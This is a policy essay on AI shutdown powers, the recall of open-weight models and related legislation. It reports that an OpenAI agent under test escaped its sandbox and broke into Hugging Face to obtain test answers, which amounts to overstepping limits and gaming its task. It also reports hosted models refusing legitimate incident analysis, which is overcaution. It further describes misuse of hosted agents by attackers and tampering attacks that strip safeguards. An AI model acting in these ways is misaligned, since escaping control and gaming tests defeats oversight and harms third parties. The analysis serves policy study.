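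In July 2026 an AI system broke into Hugging Face, an unusual case in which people can examine both the attack and the defense.

The attack took place over the weekend of July 11 to 13, and Hugging Face described it on July 16 in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The attacker uploaded a malicious dataset and exploited two weaknesses in the software that processes datasets to run its own code on one of the company's machines. From there it collected passwords and other credentials and moved into several internal systems. It used a large number of short-lived programs to carry out many thousands of separate actions.

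Hugging Face detected the intrusion through monitoring that uses AI to pick out suspicious signals. The company fixed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced credentials. It had lost control of some internal datasets, but it found no sign that anyone had tampered with the public models. It did not know who the attacker was or which model the attacker had used.

OpenAI identified the agents as its own on July 20 and said so publicly the next day. Secure Blink, a security company, reported that the agents were running GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased OpenAI model. Willison (2026) explains that OpenAI had switched off a model's safeguards and was giving it a hacking test. Instead of solving the test, the model broke out of its isolated environment and into Hugging Face to get the answers.

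The agents used familiar methods, but SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes their speed and autonomy as new.

Fortune (2026) reported that Hugging Face's response to the break-in attracted even more attention than the break-in itself. The company first tried to analyze a record of more than 17,000 events with leading hosted models. Its own account confirms that their safeguards blocked the requests. The record was full of real attack commands, and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the record from leaving the company.

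Hugging Face credits GLM-5.2 only with analyzing the attack, though some retellings say the model detected or stopped it. The company does not name the model that helped detect the intrusion. It writes that its experience is "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models," and advises defenders to have a capable model of their own tested and ready before they need it. This advice is sensible, though it also serves Hugging Face's interests because its business depends on open models.

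Advocates of open weights can argue from this episode that unequal access to models is hurting security, and Willison thinks it makes the strongest case yet. A defender urgently needed help, and only a model without a gatekeeper provided it. Advocates can also argue that a kill switch is of little use when the developer does not know it should use it. The attack came from closed models, and OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any moment, but it did not recognize what they had done until a week after the attack ended.

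Supporters of recall can answer that OpenAI found the agents, could contain them and could study its records of their actions. If a criminal had used a downloaded copy of the same model, Hugging Face might still not know who was responsible, and the criminal could have moved on to another target. Supporters can also point out that OpenAI had switched off the safeguards for the test, so the attack is not evidence of how well safeguards restrain the public versions.

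Defenders have a good case for open weights, but it is narrower than Willison suggests. GLM-5.2 was several months behind the best closed models and was still good enough, so Hugging Face did not need anyone to publish a frontier model. It might also have managed with a hosted model if it had arranged special access beforehand, since OpenAI and Anthropic let registered organizations use their strongest models for security work. But an organization that has just discovered a break-in cannot wait for a company to approve its application, and it may have good reason not to send its passwords to anyone.

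### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

The offense-defense balance is whether attackers or defenders benefit more when everyone gets the same ability. The July letter's signatories think defenders need models comparable to those attackers already use, and their case is strongest in software. A company can search its own code before anyone else sees it, it has records outsiders lack, and one fix can protect every customer who installs it.

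Attackers also have an advantage, as Kapoor and colleagues note, because they need only one flaw while defenders must deal with all of them. The main difficulty is the delay between publishing a fix and installing it. If anyone can turn the description of a flaw into a working attack in eight hours for about $20, a hospital that takes two months to update its computers is exposed for almost all of that time. A better model does not help the hospital's security team much if they cannot take the machines out of service. Chrome users are better off because their browser usually updates itself.

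When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organizations, those defenders got a head start over attackers. Publishing a model's weights gives both sides the same model on the same day, apart from a short delay like Z.ai's two weeks. This is worse for a large bank that was selected, but possibly better for a small water company that was not. The July letter's argument is more convincing for organizations that were not selected.

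Amodei agreed with much of the letter but rejected its claim that broad access necessarily favors defenders. In the statement Anthropic published, he said it was at least as likely to favor attackers, and gave biology as his main example. A sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily obtained materials. He argued that defending people against that weapon would take years even in the best case, citing Operation Warp Speed, the American Covid vaccine program.

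He is describing a future model, so the trial by Hong and colleagues does not refute him. His point about time is sound. A software company can send a repair to a billion devices overnight, but a vaccine has to be developed, tested, manufactured and distributed, and people then have to agree to take it. D/acc's clean air and early detection might reduce this delay if governments installed them before an attack. An attack on software can also kill people, but it is unlikely to spread from person to person.

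The tests that Amodei wants before release can measure how much a model helps an attacker, but not how quickly a country would produce a vaccine or a hospital would install a patch. His view could be right for biology and the letter's for security, in which case a developer might want to publish a model that is good at security and poor at virology. OpenAI tried a mild form of this with gpt-oss by roughly halving its use of several biology datasets in training. The model still did as well in biology as its general ability would predict, so keeping dangerous knowledge out of an open model will take more thorough methods.

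## Whom a shutdown power reaches, in practice and in law

A week after the July letter, Raffi Krikorian of Mozilla argued that a developer's switch does not reach the people it is supposed to stop. He was answering Dario Amodei, who had told Congress in 2023 that once a model's weights are public, nobody can monitor abuse or revoke access. Krikorian replied that the power to revoke access comes from a company's API contract, so it covers only its customers. He wrote that the people Amodei feared "were never customers." Most of the laboratories that publish the strongest open models are also outside the U.S. government's reach.

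Krikorian slightly understates what a host can do. The contract gives a host permission to cut people off, but the ability comes from controlling the machines, so a host can also stop a thief using somebody else's account. He is right, though, about people who use a foreign model or a copy they have already downloaded. Transformer noted that Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.7-Code in the week of the Fable 5 shutdown and that Z.ai published GLM-5.2 days later, and Lutnick's letter had no effect on either model.

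### Attackers who were customers

Criminals and spies do use hosted models, so it is too strong to say that a shutdown power never reaches them. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organizations and demand ransoms. Anthropic banned the accounts, built a classifier to detect similar activity and passed technical details to other companies.

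The next month, it noticed more suspicious use of Claude Code and spent ten days investigating. It concluded that a Chinese state-sponsored group had posed as a security firm and used the agent to attack about 30 organizations, breaking into a few. Anthropic banned accounts as it identified them, warned the organizations and worked with the authorities. Some security researchers complained that it published too little detail for others to check its findings. But Anthropic could read the attackers' requests. If they had run a downloaded model, investigators would have had only the traces left on the victims' computers.

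Suspension can also come too late. Bloomberg reported in February 2026 that a hacker had used Claude to help steal a large amount of data from Mexican government agencies. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the hacker had already taken the data, and had also used ChatGPT for help.

A case from Ukraine only partly fits either side's argument. In July 2025 the country's computer emergency response team described malware that used an AI model to generate the commands it ran on infected machines. The team linked it, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a Russian military intelligence group. The model was one of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen models, but the malware accessed it through Hugging Face's hosted service. Alibaba could not have stopped the attackers, but Hugging Face could have cut off the malware's commands by revoking their access keys. The attackers could then have run the model on their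 own server, though this would have taken some time and investigators might have traced the server.

A spy agency that uses a service despite its record-keeping probably does so partly for convenience and partly for quality. Open models trail the best closed ones by roughly four to seven months in hacking ability, so anyone who wants the newest capabilities has to be a customer, impersonate one or steal the weights. Revoking access during those months affects at least some of the people Amodei worries about, but once a comparable open model appears, it affects only those who haven't switched.

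### Download sites and cloud companies

Governments can also act against companies other than the developer. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that a US ban on dangerous open models would be more effective than critics think, because people get the weights from platforms such as Hugging Face or run them on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and all four companies are subject to US law. The article adds that bans on guns and on copyright infringement do not stop every offender either, yet governments consider them worthwhile.

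The argument works best for very large models. Someone who needs 16 expensive accelerators to run Kimi K3 will probably rent them, and the rental company can refuse. It works poorly for a model that fits on a laptop, since one person with a copy can supply everyone else.

A ban would also hit lawful users first, and there are many of them. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) describes a November report from two House committees on American use of Chinese models. In August, 60 percent of American requests through OpenRouter, measured in tokens, went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese. The committees warned that this could drastically understate the total, because OpenRouter does not record what companies run on their own machines. Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, all told the committees how they use such models. These companies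 would obey a ban the same day, while a ransomware gang would ignore it, though the gang might have to pay more for computing or settle for a smaller model.

### California's "full shutdown"

California's legislators faced the same limit in 2024. SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of any of their models that cost more than $100 million to train. As introduced, the bill defined this as stopping the model, including all copies and derivatives, on every computer in the custody or control of "a person," but it was unclear whether that person had to be the developer.

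Suppose a developer ran a model on its own machines and 1,000 strangers had downloaded it. If "a person" could mean any of those strangers, the developer would have had to be able to stop their copies too. No developer can do that, so on that reading the clause would have made it illegal to publish a model of that size.

Legislators then narrowed the clause. In the final bill, a full shutdown meant stopping the model's training, as well as the model and any derivatives under the developer's control. The developer in the example would have had to be able to switch off its own machines, but not the 1,000 downloaded copies. With this change, legislators made the clause possible to obey and conceded the point Krikorian would make two years later.

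By that August, the bill's text no longer gave programmers reason to fear that the models they built on might disappear. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist whose startup was backed by Andreessen Horowitz, nevertheless warned in Fortune that month that the "kill switch" would devastate open-source development by causing that fear.

Other objections survived the amendment. Meta argued that the bill would discourage companies from publishing models by making them answer for what other people did with those models. The bill did require developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm from derivatives as well as from the original model, which is much harder when a company cannot see or control the derivatives. Andreessen Horowitz campaigned against the bill on similar grounds and said it would burden startups. Mozilla feared that it would speed up the concentration of AI in a few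 large companies and make AI less safe. The most substantial dispute was therefore about liability, although the kill switch attracted more attention.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models, when smaller specialized ones might be just as dangerous, and that it could give the public a false sense of security. SB 53, which he signed a year later, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it has no shutdown clause.

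### The AI Kill Switch Act applied to three firms

On July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Democrat Ted Lieu of California and Republican Nathaniel Moran of Texas brought the *AI Kill Switch Act* before the House. A July 13 draft that Lieu posted would require certain companies to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts and shut a model down entirely (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026).

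A company comes under the bill if it meets three tests:

- It operates an AI system whose development took computing power worth more than $100 million at American cloud prices.
- It offers the system to others through "a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism."
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

Imagine three firms that have each used $150 million of computing to develop a model.

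| | Firm A only hosts | Firm B only publishes weights | Firm C does both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly revenue from the model | $2 billion from subscriptions | $600 million from helping companies run it | $800 million from its hosted version |
| Offers a hosted service | Yes | No | Yes |
| Comes under the bill | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
| Practical effect of a shutdown | Nobody can use the model | None, since the firm hosts nothing | Hosted version stops; downloaded copies keep running |

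Firm B meets the bill's computing and revenue tests and falls outside it only because it has no hosted service. A download page is arguably not a "similar mechanism" to an interface or hosted service, because it provides the model itself rather than the model's answers. Firm C could in theory escape the bill by closing its hosted service and living on support contracts, as firm B does. Few companies could earn half a billion dollars a year that way, so this loophole is probably less important than it looks.

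Firm C has a more serious problem because the draft requires it to be able to stop inference of its "covered technology" and, unlike the final version of SB 1047, does not limit this duty to copies the firm controls. Read literally, the duty would cover every downloaded copy, so firm C could not lawfully publish its weights. The sponsors do not seem to want that. According to an article posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office, Lieu said that the bill as written would not affect open-weight models, but he left open the possibility of including them later. Adding SB 1047's limit to the draft would remove the doubt.

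The bill could also apply to a company that hosts somebody else's model. A large American cloud provider that earned enough from running a Chinese open-weight model would need a switch for its own service, even though the developer in Beijing would not. This seems sensible, because only the host can stop the machines.

However, the computing threshold excludes many strong open models. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ calculations to train. One accelerator averaging 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second would need about 4 million hours to do that, which would cost about $12 million at $3 an hour. Even if failed experiments counted and tripled the figure, the model would stay well below $100 million. Anysphere built its own programming model on Kimi K2.5, and the bill would apply to that model only if Anysphere's further training made up most of the difference.

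The revenue test may exempt new models. If each model counts as a separate system, the bill did not cover Fable 5 in June 2026, because the model had earned nothing in 2025. The sponsors almost certainly do not intend to exempt a company's newest model, but the draft does not specify how to treat successive versions.

The Secretary of Homeland Security could correct such problems. Acting through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Secretary would have to revise the definitions of the companies and systems within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that. One factor the Secretary would have to consider is "the manner in which the model weights of such technology are made available."

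A Secretary could cite that factor either to exempt publishers, because they cannot comply, or to include them, because nobody can recall their models. For new models, a duty to keep a switch would amount to a ban on publishing the weights, and an agency could impose that ban by rule without another vote in Congress.

Courts might object to a rule like that. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal framework for restricting dangerous AI research, concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. It still classifies limits on open release as an administrative prior restraint, in which officials prevent publication instead of punishing it afterwards. American courts have long been suspicious of prior restraints. The concern deserves some weight because both authors work for organizations that want stronger controls on AI.

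### What would allow an emergency order

The Secretary could order the use of a shutdown switch only after determining, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a "covered incident" had occurred. Such incidents include a system resisting a lawful shutdown, hiding its abilities or actions from a monitor, or behaving in an unintended way that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage. They also include a "loss-of-control scenario," in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Events during structured testing do not count.

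In the press release *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), Lieu's office presents the bill as an answer to both the June suspension and the Hugging Face attack. Either event seems unlikely to qualify. Amazon's researchers found the Fable 5 jailbreak while testing the model, and nobody reported any actual harm from it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face attack began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. A Secretary could argue that the test ended when the agents broke into another company, but an emergency law should make clear whether it covers such a case.

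In other respects the definition is very loose. The loss-of-control category has no minimum for deaths or damage. It could therefore cover an incident Lieu has described, in which an AI agent deleted a software company's entire database in April, if the agent's operator considered the setting high-stakes. The bill might permit an order after a mistake like this but not after the discovery of a jailbreak that could help someone attack a hospital.

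### Critics and the sponsors' answer

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favors free markets, doubts that the government could use a shutdown power quickly enough to stop an intrusion. He said in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* that a federal standard could become a false baseline, with companies doing what the law requires and no longer competing to be safer. He also objected that American law does not govern Chinese systems and would put American developers at a disadvantage. He worried most about abuse of a government switch over a technology that people use to communicate. Reason notes that similar fears helped defeat an "internet kill switch" proposed in 2010.

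The text gives some support to the concern about abuse. Companies would have to be able to suspend any account that the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of breaking the law or even the company's own terms of service. Such a selective switch could silence one newspaper or rival firm. The Secretary could order its use only after a covered incident and in proportion to it, but a less scrupulous official could informally demand that a company use it, much as the government asked Anthropic to cut off one telecommunications company.

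The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* raises the objection that, at present, the Trump administration would decide when to act. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) points to the problem for companies whose work depends on a model that the government orders offline.

Lieu responds in *AI is already too powerful* (2026) that officials already have a shutdown power and use it badly. He writes that in June Washington had to improvise with a trade law, without defined thresholds or any option between doing nothing and a worldwide shutdown. Rozenshtein had made much the same complaint about standards, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026). Lieu promises that under his bill officials would restrict a model first and shut it down only when nothing less would work.

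The draft bill is weaker than promised. An order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, but the Secretary need not try the milder steps first. When writing rules for companies, the Secretary must consider graduated measures, such as slowing a model down, disabling one ability or moving essential services to an earlier version, but need not require them. These are good options. In June, for example, officials might have asked Anthropic to block certain security requests for two weeks and leave the rest of Fable 5 running. But the bill does not require companies to know their users' nationality, so another order that excluded foreigners could again lead to a shutdown for everyone. The bill also would not stop the Commerce Department from using export law again.

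The procedure would still be an improvement on a private letter. The Secretary would have to report to Congress on the incident and the reasons for the order. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider. The Secretary would then have five days to decide, and failure to answer would count as a refusal. The company could also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Meanwhile, it would have to obey the order or risk a fine of up to $20 million a day. It would also have to preserve the weights so that it could restore a wrongly suspended model.

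The bill gives the company's customers much less protection. The company must notify them where practicable, but they have no appeal of their own, and nonpublic information the company submits would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. A hospital that lost its model could not challenge the order through this procedure or obtain that evidence. For someone who fears concentrated power, this is a bigger defect than the fines.

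In *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Klaassen and Frazier (2026) consider it dangerously unclear who would use such switches, what they would shut off and when that would be justified. The bill settles who would use them. Its weakest part is its answer to when a shutdown would be justified, and the case of firm C shows that its answer to what would be shut off also needs work.

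### Recall in European law

Article 93 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission, where "necessary and appropriate," to request that the provider of a general-purpose model comply with its duties, reduce a serious systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider and can make any commitments the provider offers binding. A provider that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission could start enforcing these rules in August 2026.

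Article 93 has no exception for open weights. The Act exempts some open-source models from documentation duties, but not those that pose systemic risk, which it presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. At the $3 hourly rate used above, the American bill's $100 million threshold would buy almost five times that much computing, so the European presumption applies to considerably smaller models.

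The Commission's three options, restriction, withdrawal and recall, would each affect published weights differently. A provider can restrict a model by refusing to offer later versions in Europe. It can withdraw the model by deleting its files from download sites and asking others to delete their copies. Recall is more difficult. The Act defines it only for AI systems (products built on models), as any measure meant to get the system back, take it out of service or disable its use, and the Commission would presumably reason from that definition when dealing with models.

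The word "aiming" may give a publisher a defense. A company that removed the files, ended the license where it could, alerted every host it knew of and offered a safer replacement could argue that it had aimed to take the model out of service, even if thousands of copies kept running. The Commission could answer that a measure with so little effect does not count as a recall, but it could not make the company shut down copies beyond its control. The Commission's power to restrict a model before publication is therefore more useful for open weights, if it learns of the danger in time.

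National authorities can also act against products. If a company sells hospitals a diagnostic system built on a downloaded model and the system proves dangerous, the authorities can require the company to withdraw or recall it. They can do this without involving the model's developer. This power reaches businesses with customers and an address, but not someone running the same model privately.

Developers still mostly decide when to publish their models. Özcan and colleagues compared practice in the EU, the United States, China and Britain and found no commonly adopted standards for when or how to release advanced models openly.

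### Where the American bills stood in December 2026

The AI Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on November 26, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended on January 3. If that failed, he and Moran would have to reintroduce it, but from a stronger position, because House Democrats had elected Lieu chair of their caucus and Democrats had won majorities in both chambers. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, add that Moran would co-chair a new bipartisan AI Safety and Innovation Caucus. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring saw interest in kill switches from both parties but expected divided government to make the scope and timing of any law uncertain.

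Representative Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, introduced the Open-Source AI Leadership Act, and a House Energy and Commerce subcommittee passed it five days later, on September 1. No vote in the full committee had been reported by early December. According to *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026), a press release from his office, the bill would have the Commerce Department promote American open models and identify barriers to their adoption. The department would also publish assessments of leading models from foreign adversaries, covering censorship, data security and possible help with weapons.

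According to Evans's office, the bill would neither give developers a right to publish weights nor forbid anyone to use Chinese ones. Lawfare relayed a July Axios report in which one unnamed source close to the administration said that leading laboratories or their allies were lobbying for a ban on open-weight models. Anthropic denied ever having advocated one.

Evans's approach is to accept that American companies will keep using models that no American can switch off, and to try to give them better domestic ones. The November committee report makes a similar recommendation, which Uren supports. If this approach worked, more of the developers whose models American companies use would be subject to American law, and officials could at least talk to them before a release.

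## Arrangements between full recall and uncontrolled release

A developer that hosts its model can stop it and can cut off any customer, while one that publishes the weights gives up both powers. Several arrangements lie in between, and they can be compared on two criteria. Ideally, someone could still stop a dangerous model, but no single party could cut off a user at will.

| Arrangement | Can a dangerous model still be stopped? | Can one party cut off a user at will? |
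|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hosting | Yes | Yes, the host can |
| Immediate publication | No | No, if the user has the hardware |
| Staged release | Until the weights come out | Until the weights come out |
| Publication after a test | Only before publication | Not after publication, but the tester can block a release |
| Weights for selected institutions | Only if every holder cooperates and none leaks | Not the institutions, but everyone else |
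| Shutdown by three of five keyholders | Yes, if three agree in time | Not if several hosts run the model and the rules cover single accounts |
| Publication with dangerous knowledge removed | No, though it may do less harm | No, if the user has the hardware |

No arrangement gets both ideal answers without conditions.

### Hosting first, publishing later

In a staged release, the developer hosts a new model for a while and publishes the weights if nothing alarming happens. Moonshot AI hosted Kimi K3 for eleven days before publishing it, and Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks while security partners examined it. Users never have the protection of a possible recall and the protection of holding the weights themselves at the same time. But the developer can withdraw the model while people know least about it, when a recall is most useful.

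Two weeks is a short delay, given that Anthropic needed ten days just to investigate one espionage campaign in 2025, after it had noticed the suspicious accounts. More would come to light in a six-month delay, but other open models would probably have caught up by then, so the release would add little danger and little benefit.

To learn what people might do with the weights, the developer would also have to retrain the model itself, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

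For anyone worried about concentrated power, the main weakness is that the developer decides when the observation period ends. A company that earns money from the hosted version can always find a reason to extend it. The company could instead leave the weights with an independent trustee, who would publish them on a fixed date unless the model failed an agreed test. Someone would still have to judge the test, and the weights could be stolen from the trustee as well as from the developer.

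### A test before publication

In July 2026, Dario Amodei called for mandatory tests of both open and closed models, covering hacking, biology and flaws in a model's goals. In the statement, which Anthropic published, he also welcomed industry proposals to exempt less capable models entirely, such as those from startups and universities.

Özcan and colleagues illustrate the current lack of standards with two models from 2025. Anthropic warned that Claude Opus 4 might carry a high risk of helping with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. By July, DeepSeek's open-weight R1, updated in May, scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. DeepSeek had released it with few restrictions. General benchmarks do not measure weapons risk, so R1 may have been less dangerous, but no common test existed to compare the two models on that risk. Meta released its Llama 4 models that year without publishing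 an assessment of them against its own safety framework.

Advocates of openness fear that a mandatory test would become a license controlled by established companies. Those companies can afford months of testing and employ many of the experts who would write the standards. A slow tester could also hold up a rival without formally refusing it. The exemption only partly addresses this fear, because it protects a startup only until its model is good enough to compete with the leaders, which is when a license would begin to matter.

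Amodei denies wanting protection from competition, but the design of the test matters more than his motives. The danger of a disguised license would be much smaller if the thresholds were public, the tester had a deadline and no ties to developers, and a company could appeal to a court. Özcan and colleagues would give national AI safety institutes a leading role in setting thresholds. They point to the "safety case," in which a developer states exactly why a model is safe enough, with evidence, so outsiders can check the reasoning.

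Many safety researchers have the opposite worry, that a test will miss something. If ten of 100 models are dangerous and regulators catch nine, the tenth stays in circulation permanently. A national test also doesn't cover models published in other countries. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global and that the Chinese government would have to take part. He thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons is possible because it is in China's interest too.

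### Weights for selected institutions

A developer could also give the weights only to institutions it has checked. Özcan and colleagues suggest this for models that are too risky to publish but valuable to science. Their examples are dbGaP, an American archive of genetic studies, and UK Biobank, a large collection of health data. Each gives access only to approved researchers and sets security conditions. Özcan and colleagues also propose sandboxes where less trusted users can experiment with a model without receiving its weights.

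An approved university that runs its own copy does not depend on the host. If the model proves dangerous, the developer knows whom to contact and can require the university to delete the files under its contract. This is much better than a public appeal, but it works only if nobody has leaked the files. Meta's first Llama model leaked within a week of its release to approved researchers.

The risk of a leak grows with the number of holders. If each institution has a 1 percent chance of a leak per year, independently of the others, 20 institutions have an 18 percent chance of at least one leak per year, and 200 have an 87 percent chance. But wide distribution also makes the arrangement a check on power. Twenty copies in the hands of courts, universities and safety institutes in several countries might be a reasonable compromise for a frontier model, but a small company or a dissident would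 still depend on the host.

If the developer chooses the institutions, it can leave out its critics. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge the more basic problem that some future models may be too dangerous for any form of open release, which would leave most of the world without access to them.

### Three keys out of five

Several parties could share the authority to shut down a hosted model. Suppose five parties each hold a secret key: the developer, a national safety institute, a foreign safety institute, a trustee appointed by a court, and an association of hospitals and other users. A shutdown order is valid only if three of them sign it.

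A higher threshold makes wrongful shutdowns rarer and failures to act more common. Suppose that when somebody demands a shutdown without good reason, each keyholder has a 10 percent chance of signing anyway, through error or pressure. In a real emergency, each has an 80 percent chance of signing in time. If they decide independently, the chance that at least three sign a bad order is:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ = 0.0086, or about 0.9 percent

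The three terms are the chances that exactly three, four and five keyholders sign. The same method gives the results for other thresholds.

| Signatures needed | Chance that a bad order succeeds | Chance of failing to act in an emergency |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.03% |
| 2 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 5.8% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 26% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 67% |

A single keyholder with the same habits would carry out 10 percent of bad orders and miss 20 percent of emergencies, so requiring three of five signatures is better on both counts. Whether requiring only two would be even better depends on how common bad orders and emergencies are, and how harmful each error is. If bad orders and emergencies are equally common, requiring two is better if a missed emergency is more than about 1.4 times as harmful as a wrongful shutdown. If bad orders are ten times as common as emergencies,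 that threshold rises to about 14 times.

*An AI 'Kill Switch'*, a proposal from the campaign group ControlAI, would give switches to governments as well as developers, and possibly create an international one. If any holder could act alone, the system would be very likely to stop in an emergency but also very likely to stop for no good reason, as in the first row of the table. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) warns that a system becomes useless if the parties who share control stop it too often. A malicious holder could also extract concessions by threatening a shutdown. ARCHES sensibly concludes that developers should avoid building systems whose sudden shutdown would cause widespread harm.

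The figures also depend heavily on the keyholders being independent. If one government can give orders to three of the five, those three act as one, and the chances return to 10 and 20 percent, so five keys protect users no better than one.

A short pause could have a lower threshold than a long one. Two signatures might stop the model for 48 hours, with a third needed to extend the shutdown. Keyholders would then fail to start the pause in only 0.7 percent of emergencies, and they would have two days to examine the evidence. Only 0.9 percent of bad orders would lead to a long shutdown, but there would be more short interruptions. *Resourced Authority: A Mechanism-Design Model for Participatory Governance of Deployed AI Agents* (2026), a theoretical model, similarly has separate settings for starting and halting an AI agent. It also lets people challenge a finding and appeal to a slower,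 more trusted process.

When an order needs signatures from several keyholders, the software for counting signatures is the easy part. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (2026) describes a test of such software with three keyholders and 1,000 orders in each of seven situations. The software is designed to reject orders with too few signatures, a forged signature or the same signature twice. The test could not show whether real keyholders would stay independent or respond at night.

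Signatures also do not stop a host from switching off its own machines. To protect users against that, several independent hosts would need to hold copies of the weights and be obliged to keep running them unless three keyholders signed. If one host withdrew, its customers could move to another. The hosts should be in different countries, because otherwise one government could order them all to stop, regardless of what the keyholders had decided. A group of American hosts would probably have obeyed Howard Lutnick's letter in June 2026, as Anthropic did.

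Engineers can also build shared control into the model itself. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) describes several possible methods, such as dividing the weights so that each party holds only a part and the model runs only when all agree. This would help prevent a coup by stopping a developer from secretly using the model alone. But any party could stop the model for everyone by refusing to take part, as any one signatory could in Buterin's soft pause. According to PC Gamer's *AI kill switches have been proposed by several academic institutions*, one academic proposal would require several outside regulators to approve risky training, and compares this with the locks on nuclear weapons. The comparison fits a decision to start something dangerous better than it fits the running of a model that hospitals already rely on, where a missing approval could hurt patients.

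Finally, a rule about shutting down the whole model does not stop a host from suspending one newspaper's account. Hosts ban fraudsters every day and cannot collect three signatures each time. But a suspension could lapse after three days unless an outside keyholder confirmed it, which would give the customer somebody to appeal to. Under that rule, an outsider would at least have seen the reasons when the US government asked Anthropic to cut off a telecommunications company.

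### Safeguards that resist tampering

Other researchers accept that nobody can recall published weights and try to make them less dangerous. One approach strengthens a finished model's refusals so that they survive later changes to the weights. TAR, a well-known method of this kind that Tamirisa and colleagues proposed in 2024, simulates tampering during training so that the model learns to withstand it. A year later, Özcan and colleagues still described it as promising but at an early stage.

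Later tests were discouraging. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, five of them with added protection, against nine kinds of tampering. They scored each model from 0 to 1 on how willingly and convincingly it helped with harmful requests, and counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90 percent of its score on a general knowledge and reasoning test. Every model scored above 0.74 under at least one attack.

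TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but it also made the model much less useful. Before any tampering, the protected model scored about 0.18 on the general test, compared with 0.45 for the ordinary version. Part of the drop came from answers in the wrong format, but most came from wrong answers. When Hossain and colleagues applied TAR themselves to three models, it helped slightly on one and not at all on the others. None of the six other methods they tried withstood the strongest attacks, but some reduced the harm from weaker ones, which could be useful against careless or poorly equipped users.

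Most of the models had 8 billion parameters or fewer, though early tests on two larger ones gave similar results. Hossain and colleagues also repeat a warning from Casper and colleagues that inventors often report their safeguards survive thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training, but the best survive only several hundred when outsiders test them.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

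A model may be harder to misuse if it never learns the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. The team came from EleutherAI, which publishes open models, and Britain's AI Security Institute.

The researchers filtered the training text for some of the models. The strictest filter removed every document with enough words associated with dangerous biology, about 8 percent of the main collection. In a milder version, a small AI model rechecked some of these documents and kept the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1 percent of the computation needed for training.

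The researchers then used a public test to measure the models' knowledge of subjects related to biological weapons. Its questions are fairly harmless in themselves but indicate whether a model has learned the surrounding science. The filtered models did no better than chance on the harder form of the test, and standard tests showed no loss in their general abilities.

The protection also substantially resisted 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant biology, more than ten times what earlier methods had withstood. Training on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge, though it quickly undid one of the rival safeguards. This is the best published evidence that a protection can survive the release of a model's weights.

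But O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 steps is not many for a determined attacker. They think getting good training material may be a bigger obstacle than computing time, since the test and its related documents cost more than $200,000 to make. The people who built the filter also produced the result, so it needs the kind of outside testing that other safeguards have failed.

The evidence is also limited because the models were small and weak by 2025 standards, and the test measured knowledge of biology rather than the ability to make a weapon. A filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody gives it. Filtering also seems to work poorly against general tendencies, such as abusive language, which a model can pick up from many sources. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it works best for precise facts that appear in relatively few documents. If so, it is more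 promising for virology than for hacking, where much of the dangerous skill is ordinary programming.

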